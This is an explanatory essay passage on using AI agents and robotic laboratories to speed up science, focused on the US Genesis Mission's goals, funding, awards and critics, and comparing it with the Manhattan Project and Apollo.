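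Software could not have replaced these rounds. Cutts and colleagues checked 12 scores from existing prediction tools against the third-round results for myoglobin. Ten performed about as well as chance, or worse. The two useful scores measured only how firmly the DNA folds, not how it interacts with the protein it was supposed to bind. Prediction is more advanced for proteins than for aptamers, so software filters probably help more with proteins.

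Laboratory data accounts for only part of the improvement, because the researchers used a general AI system in the first round and a more specialised one, with better tools, in the other two. The gains between the second and third rounds, which used the same system, are therefore better evidence that the data helped. The entirely new strands for thrombin bound only weakly, and the strongest binders were versions of designs the agents had found in earlier papers.

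Each round with aptamers took about ten days, including making and delivering the DNA. The same cycle takes three to six weeks for proteins, because a laboratory has to insert genes into cells, grow the cells and purify the proteins they make. Even if thinking between rounds took no time, a year would allow about 36 rounds with aptamers but only 9 to 17 with proteins. Choosing a problem with a fast test may save a programme more time than giving its agents more chips.

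### Automated laboratories

Robots can speed up the experiments themselves. In "self-driving" materials science laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software then chooses the next one. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days. A typical doctoral student does fewer than that in four years, so the robot was about 180 times as fast.

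In the production function for research, such a robot adds experiments, which extra agents cannot supply. It also makes the agents more useful by giving them more results to work with. However, the figure of 180 applies to one kind of short, repetitive experiment. A robot can prepare a thousand cell cultures overnight, but they take as long to grow as cultures prepared by a student.

American national laboratories are starting to connect robots with computers. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, told Congress in December 2025 about a system that takes a scientist's question, reserves time on a supercomputer, analyses the output and starts an experiment. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* quotes him as saying this used to be like science fiction. The American Institute of Physics reports that Pacific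 Northwest National Laboratory commissioned an "autonomous-capable" platform for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen.

### The Genesis Mission

These laboratories are part of the Genesis Mission, the American government's main attempt to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Gil, who directs the mission, also compares it to Apollo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the largest mobilisation of federal science since Apollo (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, 2025).

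The order required the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory tools, but provided no money for it. It set deadlines of 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories and factories, and 270 days to show the platform working on one challenge.

The goal of the Genesis Mission is for American research and engineering to reach twice their present "productivity and impact" in ten years. The mission will draw on about 40,000 of the Department of Energy's scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community* (Gil, 2025), addressed to those staff, set the national laboratories a target of doubling in five years.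 Doubling in ten years requires productivity to grow by 7.2% a year, and doubling in five requires 14.9%.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams to apply AI to the national challenges, and it received more than 5,000 proposals. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winners, of which universities led 168 and national laboratories 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project that will use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely and to run them more cheaply, so it addresses some of the steps that are hardest to shorten by thinking. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, including one for SPARC's digital twin (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). It also chose six more projects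 for the first phase of funding and put the first year's total at 297.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, took the response as proof that America has "no shortage of bold ideas or talented scientists". That is hard to reconcile with the argument that a shortage of skilled people limits progress. The department turned down about 94% of the proposals. Many were probably weak, but using agents to write another 5,000 would not have increased the number it could afford to fund.

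Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. If all of it went on tokens, at the $48 to $480 a day per researcher-equivalent calculated earlier, it would pay for 21,000 to 208,000 working years. That is an upper limit, because some of the computing will train models or run simulations, and counts based on tokens can greatly overstate useful labour. Still, the donated computing could be a substantial addition to 40,000 staff.

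Gil says the mission is "limited by funding". About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but Congress had not passed a 2027 budget by late November. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee had recommended at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

### The first year and its critics

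By its first anniversary, the mission had unveiled its platform, prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI and formed a consortium of about 70 organisations. This work was mostly preparation, and the research teams had won their awards only between July and October, so it was too early to expect evidence that science had become more productive.

Gil told FedScoop that a huge amount of work remained on the data and that many scientific instruments still needed upgrading. Agents can help clean data, but CSIS points out that much of the difficulty is legal and organisational. The department's laboratories use different networks, universities store much of their own data, and an executive order cannot force outsiders to share their data.

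CSIS also doubts that the department can hire enough AI specialists, because companies pay far more. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the mission aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, so its leaders evidently do not expect computation to remove the need for skilled people.

Other critics point to proposed cuts in federal science funding. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomes the $293 million call for proposals but contrasts it with a proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research. That cut would remove about $4.8 billion a year, 16 times what the call offered, though Congress may not approve it.

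Both policies have affected some scientists. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that a federal programme funding his work was ending. He then won a Genesis award because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. A biologist with no use for AI could not have made that switch. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

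### Genesis beside the bomb and the Moon landing

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $22 billion over 5 budget years, in 2008 dollars | $98 billion over 14 budget years, in 2008 dollars | More than $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from companies, promised in the first year |
| People | 125,310 at the peak | About 400,000 at the peak | 297 project teams, with access to about 40,000 existing staff |
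| Goal | A working atomic bomb | People on the Moon | Twice the productivity and impact of American research |

Genesis is much smaller than either programme so far, and the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation since 2008. Genesis also mainly aims to get more from existing laboratories, whereas the Manhattan Project hired hundreds of thousands of people to build a new industry. Ten of the Department of Energy's laboratories already had 28,445 staff and a combined operating budget of $9.8 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

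Spending less may be reasonable, because the United States already spends $1 trillion a year on research and development, two-thirds of it by companies. Gil argues that a secret government project would be the wrong model today, when private firms are building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. If Genesis made that $1 trillion 1% more productive, the gain would be worth $10 billion a year, more than agencies and companies have promised in total.

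It would be hard to tell whether Genesis had met its goal, because "productivity and impact" has no agreed measure. CSIS lists how to define and track research output among the problems the mission has yet to solve. The Manhattan Project had a clearer test, which was whether the bomb exploded. In this respect Genesis looks more like the energy research that followed the oil crises, which had many aims, than like Apollo.

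The mission has some goals that anyone could check. Axios lists error-correcting quantum computers by 2028 and commercial fusion plants in the 2030s. But according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil and the laboratory directors declined to define success by any single goal. This protects the mission if fusion proves too hard, but it also means that no one goal can settle arguments about money as the Moon landing did for NASA.

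### Robots that build factories

Gil expects AI to speed up scientific research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Research that consists mainly of simulation might speed up that much. But for the hypothetical ten-year programme, a hundredfold speedup would mean finishing in 37 days, with 11 days for design and 26 to build and test the plant.

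Optimists reply that the physical steps are slow partly because they too depend on people. The Manhattan Project ran short of electricians and toolmakers as well as physicists. If agents could control capable robots, computation would supply manual as well as cognitive labour, and robots could make more robots. The executive order reflects a similar idea in its request for a review of factories that AI could direct.

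Robots could shorten construction a lot even if they moved no faster than people. A crew that works 40 hours a week leaves a site idle for the other 128, so robots working around the clock at the same pace would finish four years of construction in just under one. With fast design and half the testing, the ten-year programme would then take about two and a half years. The saving would be smaller where the site had to wait for deliveries or for concrete to harden, and in programmes that already work in shifts.

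Cheap construction would also change how programmes deal with uncertainty. With plenty of robots, a programme could build five prototypes at once instead of one after another. The Manhattan Project took this parallel approach to its uranium plants.

But people would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them, at something like today's pace. If the number of suitable robots doubled every year, growing from a thousand to a million would take ten years. A programme that started now would probably get little help from them during construction, while planners of one that started in the late 2030s might base its whole schedule on them.

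Testing would probably be the last stage to speed up. Robots could expose 10,000 samples of a reactor wall to radiation instead of ten, and agents could compare the results to find out which kinds of damage get worse with time. This might give engineers enough confidence to approve a wall after two years of tests instead of ten. But they would still have to wait eight years to see a crack that appears only in the eighth year.
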